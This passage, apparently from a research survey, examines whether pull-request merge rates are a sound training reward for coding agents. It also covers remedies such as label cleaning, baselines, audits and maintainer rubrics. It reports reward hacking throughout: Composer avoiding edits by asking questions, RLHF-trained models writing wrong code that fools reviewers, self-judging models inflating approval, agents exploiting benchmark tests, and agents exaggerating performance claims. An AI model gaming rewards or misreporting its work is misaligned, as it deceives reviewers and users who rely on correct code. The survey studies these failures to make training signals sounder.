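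Cursor wants Composer to ask about ambiguous requests. But the reward function never penalized Composer for asking further questions, however many it asked, and without intervention the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function to stop it.

A company that trained on merges could easily recreate both problems. If it left undecided pull requests out of the data, an agent could avoid a bad reward by abandoning difficult work as a draft. If it scored only the pull requests that an agent submitted, the agent could avoid a bad reward by asking another question instead of submitting. But neither of Composer's hacks made faulty code look correct, so they are better evidence that agents learn to avoid work they may fail at than that agents learn to fool reviewers.

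### More convincing without being more correct

The best-known evidence that training can teach a model to fool reviewers is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained one model to answer questions about stories and another to write short programs. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the programming model never received any human ratings, because the researchers didn't have enough of them. They observed that people checking a program typically wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

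Ten students with Python experience then judged programs from before and after the training. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Their approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share of correct programs barely rose. On problems where the programs from before and after training were both wrong, the students approved 29.6% of the earlier programs and 47.9% of the later ones. In the model above, d fell from 0.70 to 0.52.

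The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the model's wrong programs had become harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied more on running simple tests, which these programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for passing all of the tests, its programs became more correct, and people mistook its wrong programs for correct ones far less often.

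These results are weaker than they first appeared. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the setup. In the question-answering experiment, the software cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer correctly, and the reward model didn't see the story at all. Under these conditions, training could only teach a model to sound right. When they fixed these faults and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared.

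Chandna and colleagues checked the programming experiment less thoroughly. They found that the setup had cut off roughly a third of the prompts and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. They didn't retrain the programming model or repeat the human study, so they cast doubt on the result for code but did not refute it. They also say the general risk is real and has already appeared in products trained on users' feedback.

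A later experiment produced a similar effect with an AI judge instead of people. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a model answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without a reference solution, then trained it to produce more answers like those it had approved. The share of its answers that it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers than before. In a control experiment that rewarded correct answers instead, approval was not inflated and accuracy rose slightly.

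Zhou had kept accuracy low on purpose, by stopping the model from reasoning step by step. This matters because the agent's error rate limits how far approval can exceed correctness. In the notation used above:

M − q = (1 − q)(1 − d) − qf ≤ 1 − q

If 80% of the answers are wrong, the approval rate can exceed accuracy by up to 80 points. When the model could reason and got about 84% of problems right, the gap could be at most about 16 points, and after training it was about 9. Merge rates should likewise be less misleading for agents that rarely make mistakes, although people tend to give more capable agents harder tasks.

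Zhou's test on code involved no training. A small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and then judged them without running them. With one program per problem, the judge's approval rate was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed the tests. When the judge chose from all 16, the gap grew to 59 points, because it approved nearly all the chosen programs but only 29% passed the tests, up from 27%. A judge almost five times as large still had a gap of 38 points.

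An agent that writes several patches and submits the one a critic rates highest does much the same thing. But this judge was weak and couldn't execute code, so the result applies more to similar critics and AI reviewers than to a maintainer who runs the program.

### Imperfect tests that didn't make agents worse

Other experiments suggest that a model can train on a flawed reward for some time without learning to exploit the flaw. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained copies of a small model on 250 short Python tasks. Some copies were rewarded for passing the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and others for passing a separate set of roughly a hundred per task. Many programs that passed the original tests failed the larger set. Zhang examined 2,821 of these cases and found that about 48% of the programs were actually wrong, while most of the rest failed because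 of problems with the tests.

The rewards for wrong code didn't change the model much. The share of wrongly rewarded programs was already at its long-run level in the first few steps and hadn't grown after 400, nor did it grow in a follow-up that trained for twice as long. On tasks outside the training set, the copies trained on the larger test suites were only 0.2 percentage points ahead of those trained on the smaller ones. The model made the same mistakes before training, so training seems to have preserved existing errors without producing new tricks. When Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models, the share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow either.

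*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with a larger model and tasks from real repositories. About 26% of the distinct patches that passed the tests were wrong, and the researchers confirmed each one by running an example that exposed the error. They turned the examples into new tests for 143 of their 512 training tasks and trained the model again. In two comparisons, it passed the new tests only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than a model trained without them. In the runs without the new tests, wrong patches that passed the original tests were about as common at the end of training as at the beginning.

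Tests that rejected correct code did more harm. In one task, the issue asked for a deprecation warning without giving its wording, but a hidden test required an exact sentence. All eight of the model's attempts added a warning. Two used the exact sentence and passed, and four others failed only because their wording was different. Training therefore encouraged the model to reproduce a particular sentence, which had little to do with solving the issue. Zhang and colleagues removed or repaired such tasks, and training on the resulting set gave scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two benchmarks than training on the original tasks.

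Merge data counts many working changes as failures, because projects also close pull requests that are duplicates, go inactive or conflict with preferences nobody wrote down. Teaching agents the wrong lessons from these rejections may be a more immediate danger of training on merges than favouring changes that only look right.

These experiments provide limited reassurance. The longest training run lasted only about 800 steps, and the largest model had 9 billion parameters. A reviewer also gives an agent more to influence than a test suite does, because a reviewer's attention varies with how a change looks, while a test suite's gaps are fixed. The benchmark's tests accept some wrong patches, so its scores can't show whether the new tests reduced the number of such patches.

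### Whether users and reviewers would notice

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that exploits a flaw gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark reveals the problem. Real users are trying to get something done and will object when it doesn't work. If the reward captures what they want, raising it produces a better model by definition, and Cursor learns from each attempted hack what to repair.

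This is a good argument for problems that users notice. A programmer who asks for an edit and gets an unnecessary question will be annoyed within seconds. But a programmer who doesn't notice that an edit mishandles a rare input has no reason to reject it, and the reward will have been counted long before somebody finds the bug. The reward captures what users want only to the extent that they can judge what they get. Cursor caught the clarifying questions by monitoring how often Composer made edits, which are much easier to count than hidden bugs.

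Reviewers sometimes catch an agent's exaggerations. Qi and colleagues describe a Copilot change to a graphics project that stored some values so the program wouldn't look them up repeatedly. A reviewer asked how much this saved in practice. Copilot replied that the gains were "much smaller than initially described", and the pull request closed within four hours of opening.

But this kind of question is rare. Only 3% of the discussions of rejected performance fixes included a request for a measurement. In another case, Devin reported that a change to the scheduling program cal.com made one function 85 times faster. One maintainer suggested a stricter limit for the new speed test, another approved the change, and the first merged it about an hour after the pull request opened. Nobody reported repeating the measurement. The figure may well have been right, but training on merges would have rewarded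 a false figure just as much.

The same study also gives one of the better reasons to doubt that maintainers merge changes because they look right. It found that descriptions, tests and attached measurements didn't distinguish merged fixes from rejected ones. If longer explanations or impressive numbers persuaded maintainers, they should have been more common among the merged fixes. Numerical claims were slightly more common among the rejected ones, because of differences between agents.

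An agent trained on merges would therefore gain little from writing longer descriptions or adding more numbers, but subtler kinds of persuasion might still work. These agents mostly kept to a house style, whereas an agent in reinforcement learning would try many more variations and keep whatever got its changes merged, including features of the code that the study didn't measure.

### The nearest thing to a direct test

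The closest published test is the critic that Wang and colleagues trained on merge labels, whose choices among eight attempts at SWE-bench tasks were no better than chance. The results for smaller numbers of attempts help to show whether the critic was actively choosing bad code:

| Tasks solved by the chosen attempt (%) | Best of 2 | Best of 4 | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic trained on merges | 58.5 | 57.1 | 57.1 |
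| Critic trained on merges and rubrics | 66.8 | 72.4 | 72.1 |
| Critic trained on benchmark data only | 49.2 | 44.2 | 45.6 |
| Random choice | 57.8 | 57.8 | 57.9 |

If the merge critic had scored convincing but faulty patches higher than correct ones, its results should have fallen well below random choice as it was given more attempts to choose from. This roughly happened with the critic trained only on benchmark data, but the merge critic's results stayed level. It seems to have learned little preference for either correct or faulty patches. Choosing among eight attempts is a mild test, though, and the agents that wrote them had never trained against the critic, so they had no chance to learn its weaknesses.

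The fine-tuning experiment in the same study is more encouraging. After one round of training to imitate work that had fully survived into a merged change, an agent was better at passing tests it hadn't seen. But in reinforcement learning, the agent would produce new attempts after every update instead of copying existing work, and a slight advantage for attempts with hidden faults could build up over many rounds.

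## How do agents' pull requests change the reviewing that judges them?

As agents submit more pull requests, projects change who may contribute, how maintainers check the work and which tools they use. Decisions made under the new rules then become later merge labels. A company that reuses labels from mid-2025 may therefore be training its agent on decisions that the same projects wouldn't make today.

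Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, looked for the start of this loop in 294 widely used projects with more than 2 million pull requests and issues. They compared actual activity with an estimate of how it would have developed without the shift they date to 2025. Projects received more pull requests than expected and merged a smaller share. The merge rate fell most for people who contributed only once, to 18.18% lower than expected.

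The method can't separate the effects of AI from those of anything else that changed in 2025. It also can't show whether the extra submissions were worse or whether overworked maintainers closed more of them unread, because a pull request gets a label of 0 in either case.

### Projects that refuse outside code

*Stay away from my trash!* (Ruiz, 2026) explains why the team behind the drawing tool tldraw decided to close outsiders' pull requests automatically. The AI-written ones looked good and passed the tests, and the team had started merging some. Then Ruiz noticed that their submitters ignored the project's template, abandoned large changes and had opened dozens of pull requests in other repositories.

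Some of the changes were meant to fix bugs that didn't exist. Ruiz had been using Claude Code to turn hasty notes into proper issues, and Claude Code sometimes invented a problem. A contributor's agent would then write a fix. In the past, nobody would have put that much effort into such a poor issue.

tldraw's *Contributing* page now turns away all outside code and asks for feedback and bug reports instead. The project's older labels include merges from before Ruiz saw the pattern, while an automatic closure under the new policy gives a 0 to code that nobody may have read.

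*PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) reports that Flue, a framework for building agents, also closes every outside pull request, but converts it into an issue or a discussion. If the team likes a proposed fix and has its own agent rewrite it, the contributor's version gets a 0 and the team's gets a 1 when scored by merging. *Pull requests from new contributors are temporarily paused* explains that the note-taking app Joplin closes newcomers' pull requests without review because its maintainers lack the capacity to review them. *Why We're Pausing External Pull Requests* (Documenso, 2026) attributes Documenso's pause to increasingly frequent and sophisticated attacks that spread through the outside code a program relies on.

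Such refusals are still unusual. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) examines 281 written AI policies, 245 found by searching the 2,000 most popular active repositories on GitHub and 36 from other well-known projects and organisations. Of the 281 policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. But 67.3% require a high level of human involvement, such as testing and understanding the change, and 48.8% require contributors to disclose their use of AI.

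Most of these rules are newer than the labels in AIDev's widely used subset, which ends in July 2025. Hora and colleagues also tracked 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy. Projects created 8 of them in 2025 and 84 in 2026, and have already revised about half. One revision requires proof that AI-assisted changes work, while another removes a ban on AI-generated pull requests. Under its current rules, a project might therefore reject a pull request it once merged, or merge one it once rejected.

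Project rules can also discourage people from disclosing their use of AI. The game engine Godot bars autonomous agents and "vibe coding" (getting an AI to write code with little understanding of it) in its *Contribution policy 2026* (2026). In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) describes sending Godot a small bug fix that his team had tested in production. He disclosed his use of AI, and the project rejected the fix under its guidelines. De Icaza points out that this rewards people who don't disclose. If somebody had submitted the same fix without mentioning AI and Godot had merged it, a dataset would probably have counted it as a merged human pull request.

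### Limits on open pull requests

GitHub has built several of these restrictions into its settings. Since February 2026, a project can turn off pull requests or accept them only from people with write access, according to GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026). Turning off pull requests also hides the existing ones, so a researcher can no longer check an old label against the pull request's discussion.

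In June, GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026) announced a milder option, a cap on how many pull requests a user without write access can have open in a repository at once. Anyone who reaches the limit has to close one or get one merged before opening another. Pull requests that an agent opens count towards its user's limit, but drafts don't, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. In August, GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026) extended the cap to all of an organisation's repositories. In October, GitHub let maintainers exempt contributors by account age or by how many of their pull requests the repository had already merged, according to Pipeline Mag's *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026), an AI-generated article.

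In GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT says the limit has made the team want to review pull requests again, because a contributor can no longer open five or ten bad ones at once. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, which distributes software for Macs and Linux, says it keeps outside contributions at a level the project can handle. GitHub chose these comments to promote the feature and gives no figures for its effect on merges.

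A cap on each contributor's open pull requests could raise the merge rate without improving the agent. Suppose an agent writes ten fixes, of which four are good, and the project merges only the good ones. If the contributor submits all ten, the merge rate is 40%. With a cap of five, a contributor who can recognise the good fixes might submit those four and one other, for a merge rate of 80%. The cap can also produce misleading rejections, since a contributor may close a sound pull request to make room for a more urgent one.

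The AutoGPT project automatically closes pull requests that don't follow its template, according to GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* An agent trained on those decisions would quickly learn to fill in the template, which is useful but has little to do with whether the code works.

### Agents that prepare the decision

Other projects have kept human approval but given agents most of the work that leads up to it. Vercel did this for its AI SDK, a toolkit for adding AI features to applications. By late June 2026, the project had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests. *Building a software factory for AI SDK* (Grammel and Dodds, 2026) describes agents that each do one job, such as reproducing a bug, writing a fix or reviewing it. Within about four weeks, these agents were writing 25–35% of the pull requests that the project merged each week.

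In one case, a user asked for a way to block certain websites from an AI model's web search:

1. One agent classified the request as a feature.
2. Another wrote a short test showing that the feature was missing, then a specification for it.
3. A third wrote the code, ran a live search with Wikipedia blocked, and opened a pull request with the result as evidence.
4. A review agent found no concerns and approved the change.
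5. Grammel read the evidence and the code, then merged it.

The agents then adapted the change for two older versions of the toolkit, and Grammel merged both adaptations too. A dataset would record three merges, although Grammel had largely made one decision about one feature.

Vercel wants people to glance at documentation fixes and spend more time on riskier changes, such as a new public interface. But the agents assess the risk, and if an agent underestimates it, the reviewer may read the code less carefully. The merge label therefore depends partly on how well the agents judged and presented their own work.

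These merges also follow a lot of filtering. Vercel sorts its agents' runs into successful, flawed, blocked and manual, and ships only the successful ones. The web framework Astro filters even earlier. According to Phillips, in *How we built a software factory*, Astro's agents reproduce and fix a reported bug, then give the person who reported it a trial version. They open a pull request only if that person confirms the fix works.

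An Astro merge is therefore better evidence that the change fixes the reported bug than a typical merge from 2025, when many agents' pull requests had no such check. But the reporter usually can't tell whether the fix breaks something else. No test covered one condition in Astro's code, so agents repeatedly changed it in a way that fixed the reported bug but broke other features. They stopped after the team added a comment explaining the condition.

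### Reviews and projects that vanish from the data

*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) reviewed 50 documents from 31 companies, projects and individuals about how to handle agents' contributions. Of the 44 that took a position, 12 favoured restricting who can submit pull requests, 11 wanted to replace pull requests with something else, and 18 wanted to keep them and add new tools or records. The other three proposed leaving GitHub or abandoning pull requests and human review.

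Restriction was the response projects most often reported adopting. The repository for OpenAI's Codex, for example, accepts no outside code because Codex makes implementation fairly easy. The counts don't show how common each response is across the industry, since 22 of the documents came from vendors and the search started from a single news article.

Only one company, Zed, reported using a replacement for pull requests. Its tool, Delta, lets developers write, review and integrate changes inside conversations with agents. Zed turned off pull requests for Delta's own repository, where 33 people had committed 570 changes by mid-September 2026. None of those changes needed a pull request, so ordinary datasets of pull requests would not include them, even if the team reviewed them carefully.

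Treude and Baltes warn that review may also move elsewhere even when a change still has a pull request. If a developer questions an agent for an hour and then merges its work without commenting on GitHub, a study will probably count the merge as unreviewed. The apparent decline in review could then grow even if someone read every change carefully.

The average merge rate can also change when whole projects stop allowing pull requests. If one project merges 80 of 100 agent pull requests and another merges 20 of 100, the combined rate is 50%. If the second project stops allowing pull requests, the rate becomes 80%, even though the first project's standards haven't changed. GitHub's public interface shows a repository's current settings but not when they changed, so it is hard to tell which labels came before a restriction.

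### When one agent reviews another

Agents now review many of other agents' pull requests. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, searched public GitHub activity from January 2024 to mid-April 2026 for marks and account names that identify AI products. Of the 2,830,284 agent-authored pull requests they found, 248,641 (8.8%) had at least one AI review. The number of these reviewed pull requests rose from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to about 80,000 in the third.

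The table shows how many pull requests each agent had reviewed by its own product or by another. Some appear in both columns.

| Agent that wrote the change | Reviewed by the same product | Reviewed by another product |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 166,442 | 7,515 |
| Codex | 37,247 | 31,601 |
| Devin | 3,811 | 1,171 |
| Cursor | 0 | 2,309 |
| Claude Code | 10 | 2,042 |

Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on those from other products. Devin also commented more on its own work, while Codex showed almost no difference. This gives no evidence that products review their own changes less carefully, but the number of comments doesn't show how many faults the reviews found, and the pull requests may have differed in size and difficulty. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb had no data on whether people also reviewed the changes or which models the products were running.

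If the same model writes and reviews a change, the merge label may partly repeat the model's own judgement. An agent can correct the faults it recognises before submitting a change, so the remaining faults may be ones its model is bad at spotting. In the earlier invented example, review caught 70% of an agent's faulty changes, and one merge in five was faulty. If a reviewer that tended to miss the same faults as the agent caught only 40%, the merge rate would rise from 60% to 72% and one merge in three would be faulty, even though the quality of the agent's code hadn't changed.

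Nobody appears to have measured the size of this effect on real pull requests. AI review can also make a merge more trustworthy if it finds faults that a person would have missed. De Icaza runs review tools from Anthropic and OpenAI before reading a contributor's patch line by line, and says they regularly find design flaws and side effects that would take hours to trace by hand. A pull request merged in early 2025 probably had no such check, so the faults that got through then may differ from those that get through now.

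### Better code or different standards?

Merge rates may also change because agents write better code. De Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, and estimates that about 80% of the pull requests it receives now involve AI. The early AI fixes he found in other people's copies of the project weren't worth merging. Over the past year, contributions have improved from plainly wrong to roughly right. He welcomes them because each one shows him a problem that a user cared enough about to fix.

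This is one maintainer's impression, without merge counts. De Icaza's reviewing has also changed. He now uses AI reviewers, and he sometimes cleans up a fix for a critical bug after its author has disappeared. If SwiftTerm now merges more AI contributions, some of the increase could come from this extra work.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents' merge rates rose over time for some kinds of work, including user interfaces and new functions, fell for others, and stayed roughly level for typo fixes. If maintainers had become more or less strict in general, most of these rates would probably have moved in the same direction, so agents' improvement in particular skills plausibly explains part of the pattern. Harder tasks or stricter review could explain the declines.

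Evidence on how often people review agents' work is also mixed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that the share of merged agent pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, which is the usual rate for people's pull requests. In Amplifying's samples from later in 2026, the share was around half. The difference may be largely due to whether a study counts the developer who started the agent as a reviewer. If review did become more common, a merge from mid-2025 is weaker evidence of quality than a recent one.

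A company reusing old labels needs to know whether the agents' code or the maintainers' standards changed. If only the code improved, a 2025 label is still valid for the 2025 code, and a critic can learn from it. If the standards changed, the same code might get the opposite label today, and the critic would learn rules that maintainers no longer apply. Yu and colleagues' model became less accurate on later pull requests, but their test couldn't show which had changed.

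## What would make merge outcomes a more reliable signal?

A company can avoid outdated standards by using only recent merge labels, but recent labels still have most of the other faults. To correct for those, it can sort the labels, adjust for the project, wait to see what happens after the merge, and check the code itself.

### Cleaning the labels

Sorting should ensure that a 0 means somebody found a fault in the change and a 1 means somebody examined and accepted it. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* advises setting aside or excluding unexplained rejections. A company would also drop duplicates, abandoned changes and other workflow closures. Only 35.7% of the rejections in that study's sample showed a clear agent failure. If the same share holds for all 3,620 rejections the sample came from, about 1,290 zeros would remain alongside 6,179 ones, raising merges from 63%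 to 83% of the labels.

The remaining zeros would cover only the faulty changes that left visible evidence, and a company that runs the project's tests already knows about many of those. If a maintainer saw a subtle design flaw and closed the pull request without explaining why, cleaning would discard that label, although the agent might have learned more from it than from the ones that were kept.

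Sorting is also slow, since two people had to read each pull request in the study. Nobody appears to have measured how much sorting improves training. In the closest result, Zhang and colleagues gained two to three points by removing or repairing training tasks with faulty tests.

A company could check every pull request at the same age, say 30 days, and give no label to open ones that are still waiting for a maintainer. Open drafts that the agent has abandoned should probably get a 0, so that it can't avoid a bad reward by leaving difficult work unfinished.

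Excluding merges that nobody reviewed would remove far more data. Duma and colleagues found visible human participation on 15.9% of the pull requests in AIDev's curated subset, or about 5,300 of 33,596. Keeping only these would exclude most cases where developers merged their own agent's work unread. It would also exclude cases where developers had read the code carefully before opening the pull request, and so most of the data on Codex. Keeping unreviewed merges as a separate group with less weight therefore makes more sense. The company that runs the agent may also have logs showing whether the user looked at the diff.

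### Subtracting the expected merge rate

Even clean labels aren't comparable between projects, because some projects merge nearly everything. A company can correct for this by subtracting the merge rate it would expect:

adjusted reward = R − b

R is still 1 for a merge and 0 for a closure, but b is now the expected merge rate for that repository, agent and task instead of a single overall average. The table uses the merge rates that Qi and colleagues found for performance fixes in the groups of repositories with the highest and lowest acceptance rates.

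| Repository's expected rate | Reward for a merge | Reward for a closure | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 0.16 | −0.84 | 0.84 × 0.16 − 0.16 × 0.84 = 0 |
| 33% | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.33 × 0.67 − 0.67 × 0.33 = 0 |

A merge in the stricter repository receives about four times as much reward. An agent could no longer gain by sending more of its fixes to accepting repositories, because its average reward would be zero either way. The adjustment also gives a closure in an accepting repository a large penalty, so mislabelled rejections do the most damage there. It is therefore better to clean the labels before applying the adjustment.

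The expected rate is hard to estimate for a repository with few past decisions. If a repository has merged three out of three, its observed rate is 100%, and another merge would earn nothing. A common remedy is to pull small samples towards the overall rate:

b = (merged + k × overall rate) / (decided + k)

If k is 10 and the overall rate is 67.6%, as in the data that Yu and colleagues used, b is (3 + 6.76) / 13 = 0.75. The next merge then receives 0.25. As the repository's record grows, its own rate has more weight in b.

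The repository's history is probably the most important part of the estimate. Yu and colleagues shuffled one variable at a time to see how much worse their model became at predicting merges. Shuffling the number of earlier pull requests in the repository lowered the AUC by 0.071, compared with 0.008 for the agent and 0.005 for the type of task. The agent and the task may matter more than these figures indicate, because the names on commits already reveal much about the agent, and the researchers had to guess the task from the title.

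A company that wants to compare agents should leave the agent out of b. Otherwise it would subtract the difference it is trying to measure.

The adjusted reward still doesn't measure correctness. In the stricter repository, a merged fix earns 0.67 whether it is correct or has a bug that the reviewer missed. In the small model's notation, the gain from replacing a faulty change with a correct one is still d − f.

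If users choose the repository and the task, the adjustment doesn't change what training favours at all, on average. The baseline's average effect on the update for each action is proportional to:

Σₐ π(a | h) × b × ∇ log π(a | h) = b × ∇ Σₐ π(a | h) = b × ∇1 = 0

The sum covers every action the model could take, and the last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1. Subtracting b still makes the updates less noisy, so training needs fewer merge decisions to learn the same thing. But it changes the agent's incentives only if the agent can influence where it works or what it works on.

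### Waiting for reverts and fixes

People discover some faults after the merge, so a company could reward a merged change only if nobody reverts it or fixes a bug in it within a set period, such as 30 days.

Relabeling merges that later needed a fix would correct fairly few labels, since only 4.5% of agents' merges had a verified fix within 30 days. It would also require identifying the fixes carefully, because counting every later fix to the same files would be wrong roughly four times out of five.

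The delay is a serious problem for an agent that learns from live use. At Cursor's fastest pace, the model would be 144 versions newer after 30 days. The delay matters less for a critic, which can learn from last month's outcomes and score today's work in seconds.

Waiting could also discourage agents from repairing their own mistakes. If each fix cancelled the reward for the original change, an agent would get more reward by leaving the bug alone. The company could make an exception for bugs that the agent found itself, if it could identify them.

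A month without reported problems is weak evidence that code works if few people use it, and waiting that long still misses faults that take longer to appear. No one seems to have published an experiment that used a waiting period in training an agent, so it isn't clear whether the corrected labels would be worth the delay.

### Independent checks and audits

Somebody has to run the code to find faults that neither reviewers nor users have reported. The company can write more tests, repeat any measurement the agent claimed, and compare the program's output before and after the change.

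In the small model, 12 of every 60 merges are faulty. If new tests blocked half of those and no correct ones, the faulty share would fall from 20% to 11% (6 / 54). The tests would help less if they missed the same faults as the reviewers, which is likely if the tests cover only the obvious cases.

These checks can't be fully automatic, because a difference in output may be intended or harmless, so each case requires judgment. Some changes are also impractical to run.

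Agents can exploit tests as well. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes repairs to a coding benchmark graded by tests, after agents exploited weaknesses in its setup. The repairs included hiding the repository's earlier version history and blocking network access.

A company could audit a random sample of merges, since checking every one thoroughly would be a lot of work. If 20% of merges are faulty, an audit of 100 would estimate that rate to within about 8 percentage points, and an audit of 400 to within about 4. The sample has to be random because the most worrying faults, which training on merges might encourage, are in changes that look fine. Auditors who examined only suspicious merges would miss them.

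Audits can also feed into the reward. Suppose the company audits a share p of merges, and gives a merge 1 unless an audit finds a fault, in which case it gives −L. If the audit always finds the fault, a faulty merge earns on average:

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−L)

This is zero when L = (1 − p) / p. If the company audits 5% of merges, L has to be 19, so one failed audit would cancel the reward from 19 ordinary merges. The penalty is correct on average, but such rare, large penalties would make training unstable. A company might do better to use the audits to train a critic, or to check during training whether correctness is rising along with the merge rate.

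### Writing the maintainer's standard down

All of these corrections start from a decision whose reasons the maintainer may never have recorded. Maintainers could instead write down in advance what they would require, and the agent's work could be graded against that. Cognition, which makes and sells Devin, did this for its benchmark FrontierCode. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, launched on 8 June.

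The benchmark had 150 tasks from 36 open-source repositories. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and a rubric for each one, spending over 40 hours per task. That comes to at least 6,000 hours, whereas merge labels take no extra work from the agent's developer. The instructions were about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark, so agents had to infer from the code some of what the maintainer wanted.

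The rubrics combine several kinds of check:

| Requirement | Check |
|---|---|
| The change works | Tests that the agent hasn't seen must pass |
| It works, though agents could solve the task in many ways | A language model first adapts the tests to the agent's choice of names and wording, or adapts the code to the tests |
| It breaks nothing and is tidy | The project's build, style and similar commands must succeed |
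| The agent's own tests are meaningful | They must fail on the old code |
| It stays within scope | Limits apply to which files it changes, how many lines, and sometimes which part of a file |
| The code is well written | A language model grades the diff against the maintainer's written criteria |

Requiring tests to fail on the old code addresses a weakness that Qi and colleagues found in most of the merged performance fixes they checked for it. For the CSV bug, a test that exports "Smith, Jane" should fail before the fix and pass afterwards. The check isn't foolproof, because a test that calls a newly added function will also fail on the old code, even if it tests nothing useful.

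The maintainer marks each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. A criterion is a blocker if failing it would stop the merge, and blockers can concern scope or speed as well as correctness. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. A solution that passes them all gets a weighted score for all the criteria it satisfies, including non-blockers such as readability.

Before Cognition accepted a task for FrontierCode, the task's author had to try to write a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution that would pass the rubric. Devin also looked for ways to cheat. The author then wrote a valid solution that differed from the reference, to check that the rubric wouldn't reject it, and four more solutions of varying quality, to check that their scores fell in the right range. By Cognition's own analysis, FrontierCode's false-positive rate was 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. Outsiders can't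 easily check this, because Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them.

One task shows how demanding the rubrics can be. The agent had to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For a warning several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 printed the first line through the new function and the rest directly to the same place. The output was identical, but the solution scored zero because it broke a blocking criterion. The maintainer had a good reason for the criterion, since the first line would be separated from the rest if someone later changed where the function sends its output. Still, code that works can score zero on this task, so the benchmark measures what a maintainer would accept rather than correctness alone.

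### Scores since the launch

At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on the 50 hardest tasks, with 13.4%. It scored 34.3% on the hardest 100, a set called Main, and 51.8% on all 150. A month later, *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) reported 46.5% for the same model on Main in a revised version, FrontierCode 1.1. Scores from different versions aren't comparable. One rule in 1.1 gives zero to any run that Cognition flags for consulting online sources containing the solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

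Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, published on 27 October 2026, is harder than version 1.1. Its tasks come from 55% more repositories, it has 43% more blocking criteria, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. The table compares each model's score on the two versions.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
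| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |

The new version has more of what Cognition calls thoroughness criteria, which cover things an agent should infer without being told. For example, if the request mentions a bug in one part of the program and the same bug exists in a similar part, the agent should fix both. A maintainer who looks only at the diff could easily miss the second bug, so these criteria can reveal faults that a merge label doesn't show.

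Building the benchmark also exposed problems in merged code. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the project's own pull request, partly because Cognition's checks often found subtle problems in the original. The 80% isn't an error rate for merges, since a reference solution can differ for other reasons, such as stricter requirements. In one case, an agent found a security vulnerability, which Cognition reported to the project after a person confirmed it.

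### Rubrics as a reward

Cognition has a commercial interest in these results because it trains the SWE models, sells access to them through Devin, and ranks them on its own benchmark. SWE-2 fell from third of these eight models on version 1.1 to sixth on 2.0, but this probably does not mean that Cognition fitted the model to the older version. SWE-2 is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, whose score fell by almost the same amount. SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on the old version and 6.2 on the new one, so the gain from Cognition's training carried over.

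A written standard is easier to inspect than a maintainer's unstated one, but an agent can still learn to exploit it. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives the basic form of the reward it used in training:

R = S − λC

S is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, C is its cost, and λ is the weight on cost. If λ is 0.05 per dollar, a thorough solution that costs $4 earns 0.8, while a $1 shortcut that wrongly passes the checks earns 0.95. Penalising cost is reasonable, because users pay for it, but it makes any cheap way around the checks more attractive.

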